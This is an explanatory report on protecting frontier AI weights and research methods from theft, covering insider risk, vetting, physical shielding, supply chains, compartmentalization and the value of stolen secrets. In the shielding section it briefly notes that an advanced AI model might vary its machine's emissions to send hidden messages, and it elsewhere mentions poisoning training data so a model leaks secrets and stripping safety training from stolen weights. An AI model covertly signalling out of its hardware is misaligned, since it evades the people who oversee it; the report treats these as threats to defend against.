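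Participants in RAND's 2026 study, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, rated human intelligence (using people to obtain information) as highly feasible even for amateurs. That study concerns know-how, which an employee can give away in conversation. Experts in the 2024 study gave amateurs little chance of obtaining weights through bribery or extortion. Both studies also warn about people who mean no harm. A large part of insider risk comes from mistakes and careless habits, which loyalty does not prevent.

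### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, already had access to valuable confidential material. According to the US Department of Justice, he began copying it in May 2022. He pasted text from Google's internal files into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Over about a year he took thousands of pages describing Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. The charges concerned this infrastructure, not model weights.

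While still working for Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own AI company in China. In December 2023, Google noticed him uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the material. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It searched his past activity and only then found the earlier uploads, more than a year and a half after the first one. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China.

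Prosecutors charged him in March 2024. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to 10.

Ding didn't have to defeat any security system to read the files, and copying text into notes looks more like ordinary work than downloading a folder. Two-person approval protects the weights well but would not have helped much with documents he could open alone. Blocking uploads from company laptops to personal accounts would have closed the route he used, and a prompt review of his history after the first suspicious upload could have exposed the rest several weeks sooner. One conviction can't show how common such thefts are, because undetected thefts never reach court.

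### How many people to trust

RAND's SL3 benchmark allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights, and only through a connection that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. These limits are judgments, and they are disputed, but a simple calculation shows why the number of people matters.

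Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, whether through money, threats or their own decision. If each person's case is independent of the others, the chance that all *n* people remain trustworthy is 0.999ⁿ, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The last column gives the chance that at least two are compromised, which matters if a thief needs an accomplice to approve an operation.

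| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

Nobody has measured the 0.1 percent figure, and the calculation assumes that people are compromised independently, which would not be true of real spies. A state can use one recruit to find another, and a spy who takes part in hiring can bring in accomplices. For the same average risk, such clustering lowers the chance that a group contains at least one compromised person but raises the chance that it contains two. The last column therefore probably makes two-person approval look safer than it is, especially for people who work closely together.

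Attackers also adapt to the defense. If only 50 people can reach the weights, a state trying to steal the weights will concentrate on those 50. If that raises each person's risk of being compromised from 0.1 to 1 percent, the chance that at least one of them is compromised rises from about 5 to 40 percent. Cutting access is still worthwhile because a company can screen, support and protect 50 people much more thoroughly than 1,000, but it does little good if the company treats the 50 like everyone else.

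The official list may also be too short. Several of the experts told RAND that even well-protected systems sometimes have "break glass" access, which bypasses the usual controls in an emergency. A systems engineer may have it, or someone in the legal department who answers police requests. Some of these people know little about technology, and they may hold every relevant encryption key. A company that counts only its researchers will leave them out.

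### Screening, monitoring and departures

At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for anyone who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. It also recommends that companies tell staff they monitor use of the weights, partly as a deterrent, and watch for warning signs such as a sudden rise in the amount of data someone transfers. To test these defenses, companies would give outside testers an employee's login and have them try to steal the weights.

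Training staff to report worrying behavior or changes in behavior among their colleagues could catch some thieves early. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report that people had noticed such signs before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases in which employees were convicted of exfiltration. The report records no such signs in most of the cases, though, and thieves who escaped conviction may have hidden their behavior better.

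At SL4, the company occasionally tests employees' integrity. At SL5, nobody works near the weights without supervision, and the company protects executives and people who handle sensitive material against outside threats. Nevo also recommends clear procedures for staff to contact government agencies when they receive threats, which would give them less reason to give in to extortion.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets out a workforce program based on these ideas, which a company has to start building years ahead. It assigns each position one of five sensitivity levels based on the position's access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Employees at every level fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. The company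 rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and monitors them continuously in between. Both intervals are longer than the six months RAND suggested for SL3, so the draft relies more on monitoring between screenings.

Staff with more access have more obligations. Those at the third level report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the fourth also report their travel. Some restrictions on staff at the fifth level continue after they leave. The company can suspend access as soon as warning signs appear. Departures need particular attention because an employee who has decided to leave may still have weeks of access and a motive to take information to a new employer. According to the Justice Department, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

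A private company can ask for the same information as a government but can't check the answers against intelligence files. The draft suggests that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legislation to make up for this. Nevo proposes that American security agencies develop screening for AI staff that doesn't slow hiring too much. He thinks this may require exceptions to employment law and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

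### What vetting costs the people vetted

Compromised employees are rare, so even an accurate screening system will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose one of a lab's 1,000 employees is compromised, and screening flags 80 percent of compromised employees and 5 percent of loyal ones. It would flag about 50 loyal people and have an 80 percent chance of flagging the compromised one. These rates are invented, but any realistic rates lead to the same problem. A flag can justify a closer look, but it is poor grounds for dismissal.

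People who are monitored also lose a good deal of privacy. NIST's guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, recommends using personnel records to spot disgruntled staff and recurring conflicts, but warns that this could raise significant privacy concerns and calls for legal oversight. The draft leaves open whether companies can do the monitoring it recommends in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws.

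Heavy monitoring can also weaken security if it makes staff afraid to admit mistakes. At SL2, RAND wants it to be "very easy and blameless" to report a lost device, so that the company can disable it remotely. An employee who expects a lost laptop to trigger an investigation may spend a day looking for it first. Someone who thinks a new acquaintance may be a spy may also delay reporting it, for fear of becoming a suspect herself.

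Nationality is the hardest issue. NIST lists citizenship and nationality among the criteria a company may use to screen outside developers, and the draft standard has not settled how to screen employees who aren't US citizens to an equivalent level. The security concern is real, because a state can more easily threaten an employee's relatives if they live within its reach. Ding is a Chinese national, so his case will also strengthen calls to exclude Chinese engineers. But Montes and Hanssen were Americans with government clearances, so nationality is a poor test of loyalty. Excluding a whole nationality would turn away many loyal researchers and still miss spies whom a rival state recruited from other nationalities.

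It would be fairer for the company to ask everyone the same questions about pressure they might face, such as relatives in danger, large debts or undisclosed foreign ties, and to treat the answers mainly as reasons to offer protection. It could then limit access where a specific risk remains. People with family in authoritarian countries would still face more limits than others, but employees could at least explain their circumstances and contest the decision.

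### Theft and sabotage inside buildings

Physical attacks can be simple. A thief who took a laptop from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs got records on 17.5 million people. In London, attackers posing as overnight cleaners put keyloggers, which record everything a person types, on computers at the Sumitomo Mitsui bank and tried to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A $180 USB cable with a hidden chip gives an attacker remote control of the computer it's plugged into. RAND cites records of more than 20,000 American data breaches, almost 12 percent of which had some physical element.

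Disk encryption doesn't stop an intruder who plants a device that records the password when an authorized person logs in. Physical crime carries a higher risk of arrest than hacking, but a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals for the break-in.

At SL3, every path from a public area to the servers should have at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards sweep the premises for intruders about once an hour and for unauthorized devices about once a month. At SL4, machines that hold weights must not share a room with untrusted machines or be visible through a window. Technicians remove speakers, cameras and wireless parts from the machines that hold weights and can fill their USB ports with glue.

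Even when a network is isolated, people sometimes connect it to the outside by accident or under pressure. One expert told RAND that unintended communication with the outside happened about 300 times a year on classified government networks. An attacker can also provoke such a mistake by disrupting an important service, so that staff hurrying to repair it connect an outside device.

### Signals that leak from machines

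Side-channel attacks work because a computer's power consumption, radio emissions, sound and timing vary slightly with the data it is processing. An attacker records these variations and uses statistics to infer the data. RAND describes an experiment in which researchers extracted decryption keys from outside the room with equipment costing $3,000. A 2023 study showed that an attacker could identify passwords from the sound of typing recorded by a phone's microphone.

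Many experts think these signals carry too little information for anyone to steal a frontier model through them directly. The model's encryption key is much easier to steal this way. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in a little over four minutes, while a one-terabyte model would take about 250,000 years. A developer that limits how fast data can leave its network therefore also needs to protect its keys against very slow leaks.

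Shielding keeps many of these signals inside the building. Governments have long used such measures, known as TEMPEST. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues borrows the American intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. All equipment with a network connection to protected information must sit inside a "Red Zone", whose walls, floor and ceiling form a complete enclosure with sound insulation and radio shielding. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and the power supply has filters to stop eavesdroppers from reading signals through the wiring. The standard bans wireless equipment, so every device uses cables. Areas with no network path to the protected information are "Black Zones" and can be in the same building.

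Staff enter a Red Zone through a small vestibule with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind them. Only employees at the highest sensitivity level may go in without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, needs an escort. If an alarm goes off, guards must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is out in the open and within 15 if it is locked away.

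The machines that run the most sensitive models also need shielded racks, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels over a wide range of frequencies, letting out only one ten-billionth of their power. The draft warns that a spy might listen in, and that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send messages.

A company has to settle all of this before construction, but the draft doesn't say how much of the intelligence community's rulebook a developer must follow. A developer worried mainly about the theft of weights and keys would need fewer of the rules than one that also fears sabotage and the loss of research methods. The draft also leaves unclear what certification would mean. It lets the company's own security chief approve its buildings, though it says this may provide less assurance than government approval.

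### Whether spy-grade buildings are necessary

Experts disagree about whether the most advanced physical measures are needed. Some of the cybersecurity experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubted the measures' value, while most of the intelligence experts thought them essential. Side channels were also among the most disputed attack routes in RAND's 2024 study.

Each side has a plausible reason for its view. Cybersecurity specialists investigate many intrusions, most of which involve stolen passwords and unrepaired software. An attacker who can get in that way has no reason to intercept signals from outside the building. Intelligence officers know of operations that never became public, and some have worked for organizations that planted microphones or intercepted signals. Their experience is better evidence of what a leading state can do, but it may also lead them to expect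 such attacks on targets that a state could reach more easily by other means.

The disagreement matters less if developers take the measures in order. A company at SL2 gains little from shielded walls, because its network is an easier way in. Once a company has isolated its network, limited outgoing data and restricted access, the building becomes one of the remaining weak points, and the intelligence officers' argument becomes much stronger. Since shielding is hard to add later, a company that expects to need SL5 may reasonably pay for a suitable building shell before its network is secure enough for the walls to matter.

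### What suppliers bring in

An attacker who can't get into a developer's network can attack a company whose products or staff are already there. The attackers who compromised SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, reached Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, as well as the Pentagon and the US government's cybersecurity agency. Intruders got into Okta, which handles logins for other companies, through one of its contractors, and gained access to 366 organizations.

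Contractors don't need to work with computers to be useful to an attacker. The thieves who took data on 110 million customers from the retailer Target first broke into the systems of its heating and air-conditioning contractor. RAND also recounts press reports that the attackers behind Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, compromised five suppliers and set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant.

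Developers also build on free code written by strangers. In 2018, someone added malicious code to a widely used programming package, and people downloaded it 8 million times in the nearly two months before anyone noticed. In 2024, researchers found a back door in a common Linux tool for remote logins, which a volunteer maintainer had unknowingly accepted. Paid suppliers can also be compromised. For decades, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to dozens of governments, and weakened the machines to read those governments' messages.

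The measures for suppliers become stricter at each level. At SL1, the developer checks a product's reputation before adopting it for central operations, and at SL2 it reviews the security of every new supplier. At SL3, any supplier that could reach sensitive material must be as well protected as the developer itself. At SL5, the developer uses only hardware and software that it makes itself or buys from extremely reliable sources. Few developers can meet that requirement for AI chips, because most can't make their own and have only a handful of companies to choose from.

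Thiergart and colleagues therefore ask developers to write their security requirements into the purchase contract years ahead, while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. The contract should require isolated memory, encrypted links between chips, and protection that detects tampering and may erase the secrets inside. The chip must also refuse any firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed, which keeps intruders from changing the firmware but makes the manufacturer's signing key extremely important.

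The draft also calls for an inventory of suppliers ranked by how much damage each could do, and for contracts that hold subcontractors to the same security rules. Where possible, the developer should have more than one source for critical parts. Inspectors should X-ray important components and test their materials and electrical behavior before use and periodically afterward.

Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, the developer tests a sample to confirm that the security features work. The test can reveal a faulty design but could easily miss a few altered chips. If someone had tampered with 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 and the developer tested 100 at random, the chance of testing even one altered chip would be about 10 percent. Protection during manufacture and shipping therefore matters more than a final check.

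Individual companies can see only part of this supply chain. Nevo wants the US Department of Commerce to trace AI hardware and software from manufacture to installation, including shipping routes where someone could tamper with parts, and to identify components with only one source. The government could then approve trusted suppliers, build reserves of critical parts or pay for domestic production. He also wants the government to help chipmakers adopt tamper-resistant technology, including some it has been reluctant to share.

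## Whether research know-how can be kept secret

Capping outgoing data at 100 kilobytes per second would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model for months, but it does little to protect know-how. At that rate, a 20-page description of how the developer trained the model would get out in half a second, and the whole training program, at perhaps 50,000 lines of code, in about 20 seconds. A researcher who remembers the main idea can take it without transferring any data.

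Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built RAND's security levels for know-how, ISL1 to ISL5, around compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that each person or system can reach only the part they need. These levels add to the ones for weights, because a model's weights reveal some of the methods used to build it.

### What makes a method hard to guard

RAND's researchers sort insights by the stage at which they improve a model. One of their training examples is gradient checkpointing, which discards most of the intermediate results used to adjust the model's weights and recalculates them when needed. This takes extra computing but less memory, so a company can train a larger model on the same chips. A post-training example is low-rank adaptation, which freezes a finished model's weights and trains a much smaller set of numbers that modify them. An inference example is speculative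 decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which takes less time than writing every word itself.

Researchers have published all three methods, so nobody can protect them now. A company with an unpublished method of the same kind would have to consider six properties:

| Property | Helps the defender | Helps the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Tens of thousands of lines of code | A trick that fits in a few sentences |
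| Access | A small research team needs it | Most engineers need it |
| Medium | Code on a few controlled servers | Slides, chat messages and people's memories |
| Observability | Leaves no trace in the finished model | Customers can see it at work |
| Transferability | Works for one kind of model or chip | Works for almost any model |
| Shelf life | Obsolete within weeks | Valuable for years |

A single method can fall on both sides of the table. Speculative decoding takes one sentence to explain, but a rival who hears that sentence still has to do a lot of engineering to run it reliably for millions of customers. One of RAND's shorter examples is adding "let's think step by step" to a question, which changes how some models answer. It can be just as quick to explain what doesn't work. A researcher who mentions that her team tried something and gave up may save a rival an expensive experiment.

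Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. A developer's most important secret may be one of its smallest, so the developer can't safely reserve its best protection for a few large files. In their summary, the researchers go further and write that some of the properties that make insights valuable also make them hard to secure. This is plausible, since a method that works on many models is worth more and also tends to have more people using it.

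However, the finding that more valuable insights leak more easily rests on examples, mainly the transformer. Outsiders mostly know about insights that somebody published, and people tend to publish ideas that are easy to explain. Companies may have kept many valuable methods secret because those methods were large, obscure or confined to a small team. Outsiders could not include these in the comparison, so the link may be weaker than it looks.

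### Twenty experts and a gap score

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, and another ten contributed separately. Two weeks beforehand, participants received worksheets asking how feasible each attack was and how well each measure would work. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for real cases. It later sought comments on a draft, including from people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

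The researchers then calculated "gap scores", which compare the experts' view of an attack with their view of the defenses against it. They don't give a formula, so the following numbers are invented. If the experts gave an attack by criminal syndicates a 4 and the ISL3 defenses a 2, the gap would suggest that ISL3 was too weak. If the attack scored 2 and the defenses 5, ISL3 might be stricter than necessary. RAND used the gaps to move measures between levels.

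The report describes the ratings in two ways. According to the methods chapter, experts answered yes or no, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. According to the chapter on attacks, the experts rated each attack from 1 to 5. The difference matters because a score based on yes-or-no answers measures how many experts agreed, not how likely an attack is to succeed. If all 20 experts thought an attack was barely feasible, it would get the top score, while an attack that half of them considered almost certain to work would get a middle score.

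With 20 people, a single changed answer moves the share of agreement by five percentage points. The mix of participants also affects the result. Three specialized in human intelligence and one in AI research. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix contains no scores, so nobody outside RAND can check which ratings led to which measures.

The researchers also didn't test any measure. They didn't compare a company that uses compartments with one that doesn't, or have a tester try to persuade a researcher to reveal a secret. They acknowledge that their levels are a reasoned starting point, and "meaningful improvement at every level" is a judgment by the experts and the researchers. They don't rank the measures within a level, so a company that can implement only half of the ISL3 measures has to choose which ones itself.

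### Forty-four routes

The study lists 44 ways to obtain know-how, in the same nine categories as RAND's 2024 study of weights. Six are new:

- drawing secrets out of someone in conversation
- obtaining them from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting a camera or microphone inside it
- doctoring training data so that a model later leaks secrets

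The other 38 differ somewhat from the 38 routes from 2024. RAND no longer lists password guessing and distillation separately. It now gives seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants their own entries, although it doesn't count those two as new. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much more exposed know-how is than weights. The importance of particular routes changed more. For example, filming a screen gets a thief only slightly closer to stealing weights, but it may be enough to steal a recipe.

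The experts thought some routes were open even to an amateur, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, tricked employees, former employees and tampered software packages. These routes work mainly because defenders make mistakes. Tampering with hardware is much harder for amateurs and lone professionals, since it takes physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

Participants consistently named human intelligence as the top concern, and careless talk by employees was a large part of it. A spy can draw researchers out in person, in a technical forum or in a group chat, and online it's harder to tell who is asking. RAND's researchers add that intelligence services have long used romantic relationships to get continuing access to people, and that spies can easily find targets in frontier AI research because the community is small.

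The evidence for this top concern, elicitation through conversation, is thinner than for many of the others. The appendix gives real examples for most routes, but for elicitation it cites only training material for defense staff. That may be because successful elicitation leaves no trace and its victims don't know it happened, or because it happens less often, or yields less, than the experts fear. The available cases don't show which explanation is right.

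The evidence is better for leaks through screens. In experiments at 46 companies in eight countries in 2016, testers who looked around offices obtained sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes. The offices were ordinary ones and any confidential information counted, so we can't infer how often a visitor could read a training recipe. The results suggest, though, that staff rarely challenge a stranger who is looking at their screens.

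More elaborate methods also work. In 2014, researchers at MIT recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects that vibrated as people talked, such as a bag of chips. The Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal in 1945, and American intelligence did not find the listening device inside it until 1952. A camera or microphone hidden in a meeting room could record a whole discussion of why a training run failed, which might be more useful than the document written afterward.

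### One recipe at five levels

RAND's researchers trace an imaginary company's leaked training recipe through every level. A researcher on the data team had asked about the recipe to learn how its efficiency depended on the training data. The recipe now exists in code, an internal document, a chat message and its inventors' memories.

At ISL1, the company has sound basic security. It encrypts and logs its communications and requires more than a password to log in. But any employee can open any team's files, so an intruder who takes over one account can read the code and the document.

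At ISL2, the company restricts each team's files to the people who need them, and managers decide what to share. The data researcher asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team. He sends her a short summary of how the recipe responds to different mixtures of data, which is all she needs. An intruder in her account would find that summary but not the recipe. These limits mostly depend on habit, and a helpful colleague could still send her the full recipe.

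ISL3 makes the habit a formal system. The training team's compartment gets a meaningless codeword, ALPINE, and the data team's gets SUMMIT. Each compartment has a list of named people, which the login system enforces. An ALPINE researcher writes the summary and sends it to SUMMIT through a logged channel, where monitoring software raises an alert because it is the first message from ALPINE to SUMMIT. An employee who tried to collect secrets from many teams would leave a record of unusual requests.

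At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an administrator who controls all of SUMMIT's servers can't read ALPINE's files. A spy hired into one team would have access only to that team's secrets. Before a summary of ALPINE's work can go to someone in SUMMIT, two ALPINE members must approve it. The transfer system then re-encrypts it with SUMMIT's key and adds a mark unique to the recipient, so the company can trace her copy if it turns up at a rival. Her computer's operating system labels any document she derives from the summary and blocks her from exporting it.

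At ISL5, the teams work in separate, isolated buildings, and she doesn't know who belongs to ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a drive, which staff then wipe. The compartments use different suppliers, so one tampered product wouldn't give an attacker access to both. A foreign state would need a separate operation against each compartment.

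The four copies of the recipe need different protection at each level, and the table lists some of the main measures.

| Copy | ISL2 | ISL3 | ISL4 | ISL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Only certain roles can open it; encrypted disks | Sensitive parts come together only while a job runs | No connection to the internet | Runs only on software with mathematically proven security |
| Document | Shredding and secure disposal | Sensitivity labels, watermarks and clear desks | Copies expire automatically | Moves between compartments only under a two-person rule |
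| Chat | Approved, encrypted channels only | Limits on copying text and capturing screens | No messaging apps on personal devices, even encrypted ones | No sharing outside approved areas |
| Memory | Training about spies; reminders on leaving | Nondisclosure agreement for each compartment | Soundproof rooms; review of papers and posts | Each person works in one compartment |

These measures remove copies of code, documents and chat messages or make them harder to reach, but they can't do either to what researchers remember. The higher levels limit how many people know the recipe and where they may talk about it, though the people who invented it will always know it.

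### Where compartments fall short

RAND's example slightly overstates the security of the top levels. The researchers write that an intruder who controlled all of SUMMIT's systems at ISL4 or ISL5 would learn nothing about ALPINE. But SUMMIT still holds the summary that ALPINE sent, so the intruder would learn how the recipe depends on data. That may not matter much for a large recipe, but an expert might be able to guess the central idea of a compact one from a useful summary of its effects. Even with encryption, the writer of the summary has to judge what a clever reader could infer.

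A short idea also fits entirely into one compartment. If a company divides its know-how among ten teams and a spy joins one of them, the other nine teams' secrets are protected, but the spy can still learn that team's best idea. Compartments therefore protect a company's whole collection of methods better than they protect any single short one. This is a weakness because RAND found that some of the most valuable insights are short.

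A larger recipe can be split among compartments. Suppose a thief needs three parts, each held in a separate compartment that has a 10 percent chance of leaking in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance that all three parts leak that year is 0.1 percent, and the chance that at least one does is 27 percent. Whether splitting helps depends on how much one part is worth without the others, which varies by recipe. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because some people have to know how the parts fit together.

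Those people include whoever designs the next training run. There may be dozens of them at lower security levels, but there would have to be very few at ISL5, and a spy would concentrate on them.

Even so, the informal rule at ISL2 seems worth adopting almost everywhere. The data researcher gets the answer she needs, perhaps a day later, and dozens of people never receive a recipe they didn't need. The rule doesn't require new buildings or software.

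### Researchers who change employers

Researchers who leave take their knowledge to the next job. If 100 people know a method and 15 percent of them leave each year, about 15 people outside the company will know it after a year. If only ten people know it, one or two will. These numbers are invented, but they show why limiting access early matters more than a strict exit interview.

RAND's ISL2 measures for departures include cutting off access promptly, recovering devices, confirming that the employee has deleted company data from personal accounts, and reminding her of her continuing obligations. Most of these deal with files. Only the reminder covers what she remembers, and it works poorly if she doesn't recognize what is secret. A researcher may regard a way of tuning a model as part of her professional skill, while her former employer regards it as company property, and both may be partly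 right.

Companies can also sue. Attorneys say that AI companies are turning to trade-secret suits because engineers are in such demand and other intellectual property law gives AI technologies little protection (Schliep 2026, *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*). But such suits can fail, as one by Elon Musk's company xAI did in June 2026. xAI alleged that a former engineer had described its reinforcement learning and post-training methods for the model Grok 4 while interviewing at OpenAI.

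Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case without allowing xAI to amend its complaint. She found that xAI had not alleged enough to show that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets. She also held that merely receiving a secret isn't misappropriation under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, because acquiring one requires active conduct. The ruling didn't decide whether the engineer had disclosed anything. A candidate who volunteers secrets can still be liable, but on this reasoning the company that hears them may not be.

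This ruling decided only one complaint, and it wouldn't protect a company that asked candidates for secrets. In a suit filed in July, Apple accuses OpenAI of doing that. Mondaq's *Apple’s Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI’s Hardware Plans* reports Apple's allegation that OpenAI told candidates to bring design files and prototypes from their work at Apple to interviews. Apple's claims are unproven and concern consumer hardware. *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* (Berg, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation in return in October, alleging that a former employee had given Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product.

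A lawsuit can win damages and make a rival more careful about its interviews, but it can't make anyone forget a method, and it offers little protection against a foreign intelligence service. Suits are also much easier to bring over a downloaded file or a retained laptop than over an idea someone remembered. Trade-secret law is therefore weakest at protecting remembered ideas, as are RAND's technical measures.

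### Publication and rediscovery

Developers also reveal their own methods. RAND's researchers recommend reviewing publications at ISL4, which can stop an author from publishing a method, but outsiders may still be able to infer part of a model's architecture from published test results, or from its answers and how long they take. Once a company sells a model with a new ability, everyone knows that the ability is possible.

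Such a demonstration helps rivals even if the method stays secret. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing a demonstrated capability tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Sytsma's framework concerns capabilities, and a rival may reach the same capability by a different method. Secrecy is worth less in that case too, because keeping the original method secret no longer holds the rival back.

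Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in arguing that stolen insights could help a country make up for weaker hardware. They report that the models matched leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing, and they attribute this partly to better algorithms, including distillation. They don't claim that DeepSeek stole a method. The case shows how valuable better methods can be and suggests that a capable rival can find some of them on its own, but it is weak evidence about theft.

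How much a company gains from secrecy therefore depends on how soon someone else will discover the same thing. Suppose leaks and rediscoveries happen at random, at steady average rates. If a method would leak after *L* years on average, and a rival would find it independently after *D* years on average, the company keeps it to itself for an average of 1 / (1/*L* + 1/*D*) years. The table compares weak protection (*L* = 2) with strong protection (*L* = 10).

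| Average time until a rival finds the method | Lead with weak protection | Lead with strong protection |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.8 months | 5.7 months |
| 5 years | 17 months | 40 months |

Making leaks five times rarer adds less than a month to the lead in the first case and almost two years in the second. The figures are invented, and real discoveries don't arrive at a steady rate, since several teams often work on the same obvious problem. But the comparison shows why protecting all of a company's know-how at the same security level would be wasteful. A method that rivals are close to finding hardly justifies more than ISL2. Much stronger protection could make sense for a method that leaves no trace in the finished model, that few people need to know and that nobody else seems to be pursuing.

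Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that choice to each developer, and their framework has no way to estimate how soon a rival will find a method. The developer's researchers are best placed to guess, but they may be wrong because inventors tend to overrate the originality of their work and don't know what rivals have found and kept secret. A developer could check its guesses by recording when it expects others to publish each idea it keeps secret, then comparing those dates with what happens. After a few years, it would know which secrets had been worth keeping.

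## What a thief gains

A thief gains the difference between what it steals and what it could have had without stealing. A secret method gives an advantage only until rivals would have found it anyway, and much the same is true of a model, because anyone can download an open-weight model that trails the best closed ones by some months. The gain depends on the thief's chips and staff as well as on the secret.

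Someone who has fallen behind can also catch up without breaking in. They can distill a rival's model by training their own on its answers, or wait until somebody publishes a comparable model or rediscovers the method.

| Way to catch up | What it provides | What it still takes | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | A finished model at once | Chips to run it and software to make it useful | Until comparable models are available elsewhere |
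| Stealing methods | Better results from every later training run | Chips, data, skilled staff and months of training | Until others find or publish the same methods |
| Distilling | Some of a rival's abilities | A model to train, many accounts and further training | Until the rival's next model, which the copier must distill again |
| Waiting | Whatever others publish | Chips to run it | No lead, because everyone gets it |

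### A finished model

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that whoever steals a model's weights can run it, retrain it and profit from it without doing any research. Retraining worries safety researchers most, because a thief can remove the model's safety training by training it further on examples in which it complies with dangerous requests.

The thief also saves time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives three months as an example of the length of a training run. A rival who learned every method behind a model on the day of its release would still need those months to train one, while someone with the weights could start using the model as soon as the chips were ready.

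Chips are the main limit on how much a thief can use a stolen model. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company with a tenth of its victim's computing power could run about a tenth as many copies of the model, and would have to take the chips away from its own research or customers. Renting more may also be hard, since *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. These limits would matter much more to a state that wanted to use the model widely than to a small group that needed one copy.

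Stolen weights also come without the software used with them. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, notes that developers train models to write code inside particular programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Some of these programs are on sale, but a thief wouldn't get the developer's internal tools or the engineers who know how to run the model cheaply on thousands of chips. In *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about how AI might develop, Chinese spies and hackers steal an American company's model, and China's leading AI company then scrambles to get it running efficiently.

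A stolen model also loses value as its developer trains better ones. The thief can train the copy further, but to keep up it needs the methods behind the developer's next model too.

### Methods and the value of six months

A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who had stolen it before its inventors published it could have made every language model they trained more useful across successive generations, though the theft alone would not have given them a working model.

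A stolen method is directly useful only to a thief who can train large models. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal methods from American companies, but they do Russia little good because it has no major AI project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a thief without chips or engineers could still sell a method to someone who has them.

Better algorithms have historically halved the computing needed about every eight months, which gives a rough idea of how much a thief gains from stolen methods. At that rate, stealing a lead of *m* months multiplies the effective computing power of the thief's chips by 2^(*m*/8). Someone who stole everything a developer had discovered in the past six months would gain a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7. A training run that would have cost $500 million would then cost about $300 million.

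Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the recent rate at roughly threefold a year, which gives the same factor of 1.7. If progress sped up to a halving every four months, the same six months of secrets would be worth a factor of 2.8. The estimate assumes the thief gets all the new methods and they work equally well on its own chips, so a single stolen method would usually be worth much less.

A factor of 1.7 could decide a race between two companies with similar numbers of chips, but it would help a thief with far fewer chips much less. To make up for a tenfold shortage, the thief would need about 27 months of the leader's discoveries, which is a long time for a general method to stay secret.

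The leader also keeps adding chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Better algorithms raise the combined growth to about fifteenfold a year, or 3.9-fold in six months. A thief six months behind in both chips and methods would recover only about two and a half of those months by stealing every method.

In one respect, 1.7 may be too low. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI. A thief in their position that skipped all the experiments would more than double the computing left for training, though in practice it would still need some experiments to check that the stolen recipe worked with its own chips and data.

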